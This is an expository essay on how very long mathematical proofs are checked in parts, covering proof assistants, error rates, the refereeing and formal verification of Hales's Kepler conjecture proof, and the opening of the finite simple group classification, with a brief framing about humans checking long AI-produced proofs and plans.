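# Refereeing very long mathematical proofs, and what it shows about checking plans piece by piece

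## What it means to check an argument in parts

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions its readers already accept. One competent reader can check most proofs and vouch for the whole. A few proofs run to thousands of pages, so different people or computer programs check different parts, and somebody then has to decide whether their separate reports are enough to judge the whole proof. The outcomes have ranged from near-universal confidence to stalemates lasting years.

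AI has made the problem much larger. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. It would fill about 60,000 pages as ordinary mathematical prose, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Thomas Hales wrote in *Formal Proof* (2008) that he would consider himself very fortunate to work through a notoriously hard 1,728-page geometry paper in a year. At that pace, one reader would need about thirty-five years for the Riemann proof.

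If referees miss a mistake in such a proof, mathematicians may accept a false theorem. The consequences would be more serious if AI systems wrote equally long plans, such as for running a power grid or a research program, and people less capable than the systems had to approve them. Those people would be tempted to split each plan up and check the pieces, as mathematicians do with long proofs.

### Proofs, lemmas and referees

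Every proof starts from axioms, a short list of principles that mathematicians accept without proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even by definition. A lemma is a statement proved so that later proofs can cite it without repeating the argument.

A statement depends on every other statement its proof uses. Euclid's method for bisecting an angle, Proposition 9 of his first book, depends on Propositions 1, 3 and 8. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) maps these dependencies in forty-eight machine-checked proofs and four texts by human authors. Teams working on a large proof often draw such a map in advance and call it a blueprint. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a blueprint for the prime number theorem, from which volunteers with a few free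 hours at the weekend could pick a single statement to prove.

Before a journal publishes a proof, its editor sends the manuscript to specialists called referees, who report on whether it is correct and interesting. Some referees check a proof line by line, but many do not, as Melvyn Nathanson complained in *Desperately seeking mathematical truth* (2008). Referees also miss errors. Hales gives an example in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013): Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood refuted it.

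Many flaws are milder than Kempe's. In his first proposition, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's center, and assumes that the circles meet. They do, but his axioms don't guarantee it. Such a step is a gap because it lacks a justification, whether or not it is true.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof leaves no room for gaps, because its author spells out every inference back to the axioms. Hales gives 1 + 1 = 2 as a miniature in his 2008 article. Write S for "the next number after", so that 1 means S(0) and 2 means S(1). Applying the definition of addition twice then gives

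1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

Anything much larger has too many steps for a person to write or check by hand. Mathematicians therefore write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks each inference. The best known are HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Until recently, people did all the translating from ordinary mathematics into formal proof. AI systems can now do it, which mathematicians call autoformalization. In September 2026, Anthropic used this method to produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

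Users of a proof assistant only have to trust its kernel, a small program that checks whether each inference is valid. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, which implement three axioms and ten rules of inference. One of the rules derives a = c from a = b and b = c. Users can add their own programs to search for proofs, but every theorem still has to be created through the kernel.

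The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one its author had in mind. A person has to check that by reading the specification, the precise statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c range over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. This error does little harm, because a false statement has no proof and anyone trying to prove it would soon get stuck. An error that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because the kernel would accept the proof.

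### Parts, interfaces and a rule for putting them together

Decomposed checking means splitting an argument or plan into parts, judging each part separately, and combining the judgments into a verdict on the whole. The parts must be small enough for a local check, which judges one part using only that part and the statements it may assume. The method also needs interfaces, which are the exact statements that one part supplies to another, and a composition rule, which is a reason why sound parts make a sound whole.

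A short proof has all of this. For example, the theorem that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2 follows from three lemmas about whole numbers.

1. If n² is even, then n is even. An odd n has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd.
2. Every positive fraction equals some p/q in which p and q are not both even. While both are even, halve both; the numbers shrink each time, so the halving has to stop.
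3. If p² = 2q², then p and q are both even. Here p² is even, so p is even by Lemma 1. Write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even by Lemma 1 again.

Now suppose some fraction squares to 2. We can assume it is positive, since its negative has the same square. By Lemma 2, it equals p/q for some p and q that are not both even. Then p² = 2q², so by Lemma 3 both are even, which is a contradiction.

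Four readers could check this argument independently, one for each lemma and one for the closing paragraph. The third reader can assume Lemma 1 without knowing why it holds, and the fourth needs only the statements of Lemmas 2 and 3.

An argument can fail because one part is wrong. If we replace "even" with "a multiple of 4" throughout, the same argument seems to show that no fraction squares to 4, which is false, since 2 does. The error is in the new Lemma 1, because 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. The theorem would be false even though the other three readers had made no mistakes.

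A proof can fail where one part relies on another, even if each part is sound on its own. Suppose Lemma 1 had been the statement that if n is even, then n² is even. Its reader would correctly pass it. The third reader, remembering "the lemma about squares and even numbers", would pass Lemma 3 as well. But Lemma 3 needs the converse, that if n² is even, then n is even, and nobody has proved it.

Suppose the proof of Lemma 1 cites Lemma 3, whose proof cites Lemma 1. Two readers, each checking one of these lemmas, could both correctly report that their lemma follows from what it may assume, but the circular argument would prove neither. Checking each lemma separately is therefore enough only if the lemmas can be put in an order where each uses only earlier ones. No check of a single lemma can establish that, so somebody has to check the dependencies across the whole proof.

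Proof assistants do most of this bookkeeping. A Lean file will not compile if it cites a lemma in the wrong direction or if two lemmas each depend on the other. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 modules of the proof through the Lean kernel with no rejections. The top-level statement still needed human judgment. For that, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), relied on Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

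### Why proof looks like the best case

Dividing the work of checking a proof is unusually safe because a lemma, once proved, stays proved whatever else anyone proves later. Readers can work in any order, even years apart, and nothing a later reader discovers can undo an earlier reader's valid check. Avigad (2019) points out in *Reliability of mathematical inference* that an author can also often mend the proof of a single lemma without altering the rest of the argument.

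The other advantage is that valid steps combine into a valid argument. A valid step never leads from true statements to a false one, so neither does a chain of valid steps, whether it has ten or ten million, although a longer chain is harder for people to check. Plans have neither advantage, because one action can change the conditions under which another was approved.

### The arithmetic of hidden errors

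A proof guarantees its conclusion only if every step is valid, which is hard to achieve in a long proof. Suppose a very careful author writes a proof of 10,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that the proof contains no error is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In general, with n steps and a small error rate p, the chance is close to e^(−np), so it depends on the expected number of errors, np, which here is exactly one. Viteri and DeDeo trace the worry about accumulating errors back to David Hume and note that at 1 error per 1,000 steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

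Mathematics is evidently in better shape than that, partly because a theorem is usually true even when its proof contains an error. Hales (2013) calls incorrect proofs of correct statements too abundant to catalogue. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated error-finder over more than 65,000 mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6% depending on the field, though the error-finder's own mistakes affect these rates. Most mathematicians would be surprised if a similar share of theorems were false.

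Redundancy also helps. A conclusion that rests on a single chain of 200 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, fails about 18% of the time. If the author has two separate routes of 100 steps each, both fail less than 1% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo found that real proofs are dense networks with many routes between claims. In their model of how readers form beliefs, this lets readers become nearly certain of a theorem even when each single inference is fairly unreliable. As they point out, the model describes belief, not truth, so readers could become confident just as abruptly in a theorem that contains a real error.

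Most of the protection, though, comes from other readers. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with one expected error, a reader who catches 90% of errors reduces the expected number to 0.1, if the author repairs whatever the reader finds. The chance of a faultless proof then rises from 37% to about 90%. A second, independent reader of the same quality reduces the expected number to 0.01 and raises the chance to about 99%.

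This holds only if the readers are independent. If both learned the subject from the same book and find the same false steps obvious, they may miss the same 10% of errors, and the second reading then adds nothing. If only half of each reader's misses are common to all readers, two readers catch about 95% of errors, and a hundred still catch about 95%, because no one catches the shared ones. Hales mentions a case from physics in which several calculations of a prediction agreed with one another but not with experiment. The cause was an arithmetic error, and the calculations had been less independent than people had believed.

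Hales argued in 2008 that if n separately designed proof assistants each wrongly accept a proof with probability p, they all do so with probability roughly pⁿ. Lean's developers follow this principle and recommend running a finished proof through several checkers by different authors. This worked well for years. Then in 2026, Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*, powerful AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs, and the number found in the Lean kernel and the other checkers briefly spiked. The principle still holds, since different checkers need not have the same bug. But Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, which suggests he did not want to rely on multiple checkers alone.

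All of this assumes that readers check every step, which referees of very long proofs often cannot do. If someone checks 1,000 of the 10,000 steps perfectly and finds no errors, the chance that the whole proof is faultless rises only from 37% to 41%, because the other 9,000 steps are as risky as before. A clean sample is also evidence that the author was careful, so the reader may reasonably gain more confidence than that. But an author who made three errors in every thousand steps would still produce a clean sample of 1,000 about one time in twenty, and would have about 27 errors in the rest. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were in roughly this position. Every local statement they checked turned out to be correct, but they still could not certify the whole proof.

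## The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees and then a machine

In a 1611 booklet about why snowflakes have six sides, Johannes Kepler claimed that the tightest way to pack equal balls is the way grocers pile oranges, with each ball resting in a hollow of the layer below. Mathematicians call this the face-centered cubic packing. Its density, the share of space that the balls fill, is π/√18, or about 74.05%. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser.

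If the balls have radius 1, the pattern repeats in cubes of side 2√2, with a ball centered on every corner and in the middle of every face. Eight cubes share each corner ball and two share each face ball, so a cube contains 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 balls. Their volume is 4 × 4π/3 = 16π/3 and the cube's is 16√2, so the density is π/(3√2), which equals π/√18.

Proving that nothing does better is much harder. A single ball can fill more than 74.05% of its region, meaning the space closer to it than to any other ball. If twelve balls touch a thirteenth, spaced as evenly as possible, the middle ball's region is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5% of it. This does not disprove the conjecture, because such clusters cannot fill the whole of space. But a proof has to consider each ball's region together with its neighbors' regions, rather than bound each one separately. László Fejes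 Tóth, a Hungarian geometer, proposed a way to do this in 1953, and he was also the first to suggest using a computer.

Others had claimed a proof before Hales did. Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley published a 100-page proof in 1993, but Hales challenged it with explicit counterexamples, and most mathematicians came to reject it. So journal editors had reason to be careful when Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

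### The proof of 1998

Hales and Ferguson argued by contradiction. They supposed that some packing was denser than Kepler's and showed that it would have to contain a cluster of balls that cannot exist.

The proof first divides space into regions called decomposition stars, one for each ball, and gives each star a score that depends only on the balls near its center. If a packing were denser than Kepler's, some star would have to score above a fixed limit. This reduced a question about infinitely many balls to one about a small cluster.

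Next they recorded which balls in the cluster lie close together as a graph, a network with a dot for each neighbor of the central ball and a line between two dots if those neighbors are close. The graph fits on the surface of a sphere without any lines crossing. Hales and Ferguson proved that the graph of any counterexample would have to meet a list of conditions, and they called graphs that meet them tame. A computer program listed the tame graphs and found about 5,000.

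They then had to show that no real cluster of balls fits any of these graphs, apart from those of Kepler's packing and a close relative with the same density. The distances and angles in a cluster obey nonlinear inequalities, which are hard to solve together, so Hales and Ferguson replaced them with linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) give a toy example in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Suppose a cluster needs a number x with x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. Replace x² with a new variable y, and assume only that y ≥ 4. Then x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible. Any solution to the original system would also solve the simplified one, so if the simplified system has no solution, neither does the original. Computers can test systems of linear inequalities with a standard method called linear programming, and the 1998 proof needed about 100,000 linear programs.

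The proof also used nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which a computer had to prove too. A computer cannot try every value of a variable, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which works with whole ranges of values at once. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. These bounds don't settle the claim because they allow negative values. If we split the range in half, the difference is at least 0.01 for x from 1 to 1.5 and at least 0.39 for x from 1.5 to 2, which proves the claim. The inequalities in the Kepler proof had up to six variables, the lengths of the six edges of a tetrahedron. Halving all six ranges produces 64 smaller boxes, and halving them again produces 4,096, so the programs needed many shortcuts to finish in days or weeks.

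The conjecture follows if the written argument is right, the list of graphs is complete, none of the linear programs has a solution and every inequality is true. In principle, a referee could check each of these separately, which makes the proof well suited to checking piece by piece.

### What the referees could and could not do

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed twelve, led by László's son, Gábor Fejes Tóth, of the Alfréd Rényi Institute in Budapest. They did most of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University.

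The referees had to find out whether the programs did what the proof needed. Running them again would have shown only that they gave the same answers twice, and the code and its data took up three gigabytes, too much to read. Instead, the referees reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, studied the assumptions built into the code, tested it for consistency, ran some experiments of their own and checked particular assertions in detail.

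In July 2002, Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors and the approach made sense to them, but they had not checked every line of code and could not rule errors out. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". The 99% seems to have expressed strong conviction, since nobody had a method for calculating such a figure.

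MacPherson wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. The 250 pages were split into five papers, each written up as the computer finished that part, and their notation and definitions did not quite match. He had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. The mismatches made the proof much harder to check in parts, because a referee who has to work out whether a word means the same thing in two papers cannot judge either paper alone.

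The editors who eventually published the full proof attributed the difficulty of refereeing it to "a large number of inequalities having little internal structure" and a complicated tree of cases, according to their foreword, which Hales, Harrison and colleagues quote in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. A mathematician reading an ordinary lemma can often see why it ought to be true, and a wrong one tends to look odd. Readers get no such help with an inequality in six variables that holds by a narrow margin, so checking fifty of them by hand would tell a referee little about whether the next one is true.

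The code was worse. Hales and colleagues later listed what made it so hard to verify, and they were describing their own side's work:

- Hales's programs came to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's to 137,000, though many of those were copies. A 1997 proof of the four-color theorem, the other famous computer-assisted proof, needed fewer than 3,000.
- The calculations had taken four years and thousands of separate runs. Hales had given each one a label, but a reader who searched the posted code for calculation 821707685, which the proof cites, would not find it.
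- Computers in the 1990s could barely manage the job, so the authors had optimized the code heavily, often without a comment to explain how.
- The interval arithmetic depended on telling the processor whether to round up or down, and the code changed this setting at least 400 times.

The rounding setting is a small example of why some things are hard to check piece by piece. Once a program changes it, it affects every later calculation until something changes it back. A referee could read a routine line by line, find it correct and still be wrong about what it computes, because an earlier routine had left the processor rounding the other way.

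As a precaution, Hales and Ferguson had each written their own version of the programs for proving inequalities and compared the results. This would catch a mistake in one version, but not a flaw in the algorithms, which both versions used.

The graph search got the least attention. The papers only sketched it, and according to Hales and colleagues the referees only glanced at its 2,000 lines of Java. If the program had missed a graph, the proof would have overlooked a family of possible counterexamples, and nothing later in the argument would have revealed the omission.

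### Publication without a certificate

The *Annals* printed an abridged version in 2005. The full proof, in six papers, filled a special issue of *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors of the *Annals* had at first planned to attach a warning that parts of the paper were impossible to check. Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths lab*, reported that the journal had decided the computer parts of such proofs were essentially uncheckable.

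The journal eventually adopted a general policy, which still appears on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors have guarded against error, for example by using interval arithmetic to control rounding errors, repeating calculations to catch machine faults, and writing code that an interested person can readily check. Hales's code met the first two of these standards much better than the last. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now also require authors to be human and to declare any use of AI.

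The policy is a sensible compromise, but it checks the authors' habits instead of the proof. Most mathematicians still considered the whole proof correct, according to a review of the 2005 paper quoted by Poonen (2018), but Hales wanted more than their acceptance.

### Rewriting the proof for a machine

In January 2003, while the paper was still unpublished, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof. He named it Flyspeck, after the letters F, P and K in "Formal Proof of Kepler", and guessed that it would take 20 person-years. Pierre Deligne, a geometer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, disapproved, saying, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." A formal proof of this size lets people be certain of a result without understanding the proof.

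Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that he spent most of his own time on the project on mathematics rather than code. Each week he asked himself whether it would help more to improve the proof or to formalize it as it stood, and until shortly before the end the answer was to improve it. People who formalize a theorem often start from a polished, second-generation proof, but his was new and had never been fully reviewed.

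Early in the rewriting, spelling out the rules for decomposition stars lengthened the text to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 the French mathematician Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up space. Hales adopted it, which shortened the text. The new method needed more cases and longer calculations, but that suited the project because a computer was going to check everything.

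With Marchal's division of space, most of the proof reduces to one short inequality. The balls again have radius 1, so two centers are never less than 2 apart, and one ball is centered at the origin. Every other ball whose center is at a distance t between 2 and 2.52 from the origin gets a weight of (2.52 − t)/0.52, which is 1 if it touches the central ball and 0 if t is 2.52. The inequality is that these weights add up to at most 12. In Kepler's packing they add up to exactly 12, because every ball touches twelve others. If thirteen balls are within this range, the inequality implies that their average distance is at least 2.04. A separate argument shows that no more than 15 neighbors need to be considered.

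Hales published the rewritten proof in 2012 as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, which served as the blueprint for the formal proof. He made the chapters as independent of one another as he could, broke long proofs into short lemmas and stated every hypothesis. Each lemma had a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY for a fact about right triangles, which linked the printed version to the formal one even when the numbering changed. The statements of the lemmas served as a specification for the project, so people in different places could prove them by any method, as teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did.

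Even the blueprint was incomplete. It omitted the proof of one inequality about Marchal's cells, describing it as a delicate computer calculation, and the team had to write an 84-page appendix to supply this proof and other details.

### Four parts, two proof assistants

The team divided the work by the parts of the proof: the text, the list of graphs, the inequalities and the linear programs. They formalized the graphs in Isabelle and everything else in HOL Light.

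A single HOL Light session covered the text and the linear programs. Its result, which the Flyspeck team displayed when it announced completion on August 10, 2014, has this form:

(the list of graphs is complete) and (the nonlinear inequalities hold) ⟹ the Kepler conjecture.

The two conditions on the left are the interfaces between parts of the proof, so the people who verified the inequalities knew exactly what they had to prove for the rest of the proof to hold.

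The text of the 2012 book was rewritten as proof scripts that HOL Light could check in about five hours on one processor. John Harrison, the creator of HOL Light, supplied much of the background, including the theory of volume and polyhedra. Mark Adams exported the individual steps of the main argument and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate program designed with particular attention to trustworthiness.

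Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich rewrote the Java search for tame graphs as a program inside Isabelle, where they could prove theorems about it. The search builds graphs piece by piece and abandons a partial graph once it can no longer become tame. Bauer and Nipkow had to prove that it never abandons one too early. Clever rules for abandoning graphs made the search fast but were hard to justify, and simple rules took too long, so they chose rules in between. They did not have to prove that every graph on the final list is tame, because an extra graph only means one more case for the linear programs to rule out. With the original definition of tameness, the program went through about 20 million graphs and left 2,771. The blueprint's looser definition raised these figures to 2 billion and 18,762.

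Alexey Solovyev, then a doctoral student at Pittsburgh, wrote a tool that proves the inequalities by interval arithmetic inside HOL Light, so that every addition and multiplication is itself a theorem. Ordinary code first works out how to divide each inequality's domain into smaller boxes, and HOL Light then proves the inequality on each one. The team split several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and ran them on Microsoft's cloud computers, which took about 5,000 processor-hours. This was roughly 500 times as long as Hales's unverified version of the calculation, which took about 10 hours. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the whole run and got identical results.

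The team spread the work over many sessions, but HOL Light does not let one session pass a theorem to another. They therefore built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session only if its statement matches, along with every definition, type and axiom behind it, back to the kernel. They then reassembled the 23,000 pieces in this version to make sure none was missing.

HOL Light verified all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours. An ordinary program found a certificate for each one, which is a list of multipliers that turn the inequalities into a contradiction. In the toy case above, the multipliers are all 1, and adding −x ≤ −2, −y ≤ −4 and x + y ≤ 3 gives 0 ≤ −3. HOL Light only had to do the multiplying and adding, not solve the linear programs itself. Bugs in the program that finds the certificates don't undermine the proof, because a bad certificate fails to produce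 a contradiction.

This division between finding and checking is much of the reason the project could work. The search programs were fast and complicated, but nobody had to trust them, and the part that everyone had to trust stayed small. The referees in Budapest couldn't separate the two, because nothing in the original output would have let them confirm an answer without trusting the program that produced it.

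Flyspeck took about 20 work-years, as Hales had guessed, and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts. It was similar in size and complexity to the formal proof of the odd-order theorem, a landmark in algebra, which another team had completed two years earlier. Formalizing the 300-page text took about one work-year for every 15 pages, although much of the effort went into the calculations. By 2026, AI systems had drastically reduced the work required. The official account appeared in 2017, after an anonymous referee had rerun the proof scripts, which took patience and computer time but very little knowledge of geometry.

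### What the formalization found

The most serious error was in the main estimate, technically the hardest part of the written argument. Hales and his colleagues found it while preparing the blueprint, before anyone had formalized that part.

The links between nearby balls divide the sphere around the central ball into regions, and the proof needed each region to have a simple polygon as its boundary. A region fails this requirement if it contains a separate group of balls. In such cases the 1998 proof slid the group, which leaves the relevant quantities unchanged, until it was close enough to the boundary for a new link to form. Hales and Ferguson had not considered that a ball in the group might first bump into a ball beyond the boundary, which would stop the slide too soon.

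The revision, published in 2010, closes the gap with thirteen lemmas showing that the collision never happens, because the balls along that stretch of shore always keep the other two apart. The original claim was true, but its justification was incomplete. In the preface to the collected papers (Hales and Ferguson 2011, *The Kepler Conjecture*), the editor Jeffrey Lagarias counts this as the one logical gap that the early formalization work uncovered.

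The revision also has a list of more than forty errata. Most are trivial, such as "supposed" for "suppose" or 0.2274 for 0.02274. The interesting ones occur where one part of the proof relies on another:

- The main estimate is a theorem about one kind of region, but two later passages apply it to smaller regions. Its proof does cover those, so the authors only had to reword the theorem.
- Several lemmas cite an earlier theorem for something that its proof establishes and its statement does not.
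- Two definitions of the same term disagree about whether to allow a certain special case.
- One lemma takes a bound from an earlier theorem that does not directly imply it. Repairing this took a new argument and several new computer calculations.

Someone who checked only the theorem, or only the passage that used it, could have missed all of these mistakes. They are similar to citing a lemma in the wrong direction, though milder. An author who remembers what a theorem's proof shows will not notice that the statement leaves some of that out. A proof assistant uses only the statement, so the author has to fix the wording.

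The feared computer code held up well by comparison. The 1998 list of graphs was complete, although it had 5,128 entries where 2,771 would have been enough, because it included duplicates and some graphs that were not tame. Formalization exposed a bug in the Java program, in a shortcut that exploited symmetry. The original proof had never triggered the bug, so the program's output was correct. But when Hales used the program for an early draft of the blueprint, with a different definition of tameness, the bug caused it to miss two graphs. Even thorough testing on the original problem would have given referees no reason to expect this.

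Over the whole project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors, none of which threatened the theorem. The referees were justified in being 99% certain of the proof and in not claiming complete certainty, since the version they reviewed did contain a gap.

The formal proof follows the blueprint, which divides space differently and uses a new set of inequalities, so Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the original proof or its code. Flyspeck settled the conjecture but left open whether the 2006 papers, even with their corrections, are free of error.

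### What readers still have to trust

A reader who accepts the formal proof still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. The formal statement describes a packing as a set V of points, the centers of balls of radius 1, with any two at least 2 apart. It then says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most

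πr³/√18 + cr²

of the centers. To see why this is Kepler's claim, divide by r³. Each small ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of centers divided by r³ is the density, apart from effects at the container's edge. It is therefore at most π/√18 + c/r, and the last term disappears as r grows.

The team chose this form to avoid needing a definition of volume, which readers would also have had to check. The statement is short enough for any mathematician to read, but a small typo could have made it meaningless. If someone had typed r³ instead of r² in the last term, the statement would have been trivially true, because a large enough c would make the bound hold for every packing. The team also added a theorem confirming that the symbols for square root, distance, π and so on have their usual meanings.

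Readers also have to trust the kernels. Other researchers have examined HOL Light's kernel closely and verified it formally. The graph search requires more trust, because Isabelle translated it into ordinary program code, ran that code and accepted the answer as a theorem. Checking every step through Isabelle's basic rules of inference would have taken far too long.

Isabelle proved that the list of graphs is complete, and the HOL Light proof relied on that result without proving it. No tool could transfer the theorem between the two systems, so somebody translated the statement and all the definitions it depends on by hand. The official account calls this translation the project's greatest vulnerability to error, but gives reasons not to worry much. The translation was rote and involved no mathematical reasoning, and both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file. The theorem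 is also about a finite number of graphs with at most fifteen nodes each, so in principle it could be written as a huge logic problem in true-or-false variables, which would have the same answer in any sound system.

These arguments seem convincing, but they are the kind of informal expert argument that Flyspeck was supposed to make unnecessary. Adams, who audited the project, held that an auditor has to assume the author of a formal proof may be trying to cheat, and should not rely on an innocent mistake being unlikely. Nobody suspected Hales's team of cheating, but the standard matters more when the author is a stranger or a program.

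Hales is blunter in his retrospective, where he calls the hand translation the weakest link in the project. He traces the problem to a program he wrote around 1993 to generate planar graphs. Bauer and Nipkow took that program as their definition of a planar graph, so he later had to prove in HOL Light that it agreed with the definition in the rest of the proof. By then he was working on a translation of a translation of a translation of old Java code that was not written for verification. He found the work very unpleasant and says that a reimplementation is sorely needed.

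He also regrets that the project ended up with three libraries for handling lists, which differed in subtle ways. Keeping the printed and formal versions consistent took considerable effort, and if he did it again, he would want software to generate one from the other. He thinks a better choice of inequalities might let the whole verification run on a laptop. But he counts the collaboration among the project's happiest results.

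When Hales wrote, the weakest link was still in place, though others had begun to replace it. Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, had automatically translated the graph classification in 2018. Harrison had turned that translation into HOL Light definitions, and Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could check the classification itself in about 3,000 hours of computing. Hales noted that for that check to count, someone would first have to confirm that Harrison's definitions matched the ones Hales had translated himself.

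## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof spread over hundreds of papers

About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, publishing it as more than 500 articles over several decades. The Kepler proof had only two authors, and Flyspeck eventually produced a single blueprint for it. Journals sent the classification articles to referees one at a time, and nobody refereed the whole proof. When the leader of the effort announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, one of the main cases depended on a manuscript that its author had never completed.

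### Simple groups and the list of them

A group is a collection of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in turn. Two examples are the set of 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same and the set of all possible shuffles of a pack of cards.

Some groups break into smaller ones, as whole numbers break into factors. A regular hexagon has six rotations, through multiples of 60°. Three of them (0°, 120° and 240°) form a group of their own, and if we ignore the difference between rotations that are 120° or 240° apart, only two remain. So this group of 6 breaks into a group of 3 and a group of 2. A simple group does not break up, much as a prime number does not factor. Every finite group breaks into simple groups, and always into the same ones. Unlike primes, though, the same simple groups can combine to make different groups. An equilateral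 triangle's three rotations and three reflections also break into a group of 3 and a group of 2, but they combine differently from the hexagon's rotations.

A group can be broken up only if it has a normal subgroup, which is a smaller group inside it that contains, along with each transformation, every other of the same kind. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty triangular faces, form a group. Two of these rotations are of the same kind if one becomes the other when we view the solid from a different but identical-looking angle. There is one rotation through 0°, and there are 15 through 180°, 20 through 120°, 12 through 72° and 12 through 144°, with each angle giving one kind. A normal subgroup must contain the 0° rotation and either all or none of each other kind. Its size must also divide 60, but 1 plus any selection from 15, 20, 12 and 12 divides 60 only if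 we select none or all of them. So the group is simple, and it is the smallest simple group whose size is not a prime number.

The classification theorem is a complete list of the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from a company that builds AI for mathematics, gives it as follows:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, which are like the rotations of a polygon with a prime number of sides;
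- the alternating groups, which consist of the shuffles of five or more cards that take an even number of swaps;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most of which consist of matrices over a finite number system;
- 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family.

The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. The classification theorem requires both constructing the groups and proving that none are missing. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups and eight of the families, but does not cover the proof that none are missing.

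That other half accounts for most of the length. The usual estimate is about 15,000 pages, a figure that *The Enormous Theorem* had already given in Scientific American in 1985. Some estimates are closer to 20,000.

### How a hundred people divided the proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a simple group is missing from the list, and let G be the smallest one. As Testa (2026) explained in a lecture at Tsinghua University, every smaller group inside G breaks into simple groups that are smaller than G and therefore on the list. The task is to show that G is on the list too.

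The assumption that every smaller simple group inside G was on the list made it possible to divide the work. An author could take one type of G and use everything known about the groups on the list, without waiting for colleagues to finish the other types. But the assumption also made the cases depend on each other. Suppose a mistake in one case had left a simple group H off the list. Larger groups containing H could then fall under other cases, and the papers on those cases would not apply to them. A gap in one case would therefore weaken all the others, even if the papers on them contained no mistakes.

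The next step was to choose something inside G to study, and in 1954 Richard Brauer proposed involutions, which are elements that undo themselves, such as a half-turn. The centralizer of an involution is the set of elements that commute with it, meaning that doing the two in either order gives the same result. In the icosahedron's group, a half-turn commutes with exactly four rotations: the one through 0°, itself, and the half-turns about two perpendicular axes. No other finite simple group contains an involution that commutes with exactly four elements, so the size of this centralizer is enough to identify the group.

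Brauer's strategy works only if G contains an involution. Every group of even size contains one, and Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in a 255-page paper in 1963 that every finite simple group has even size unless it is cyclic of prime order.

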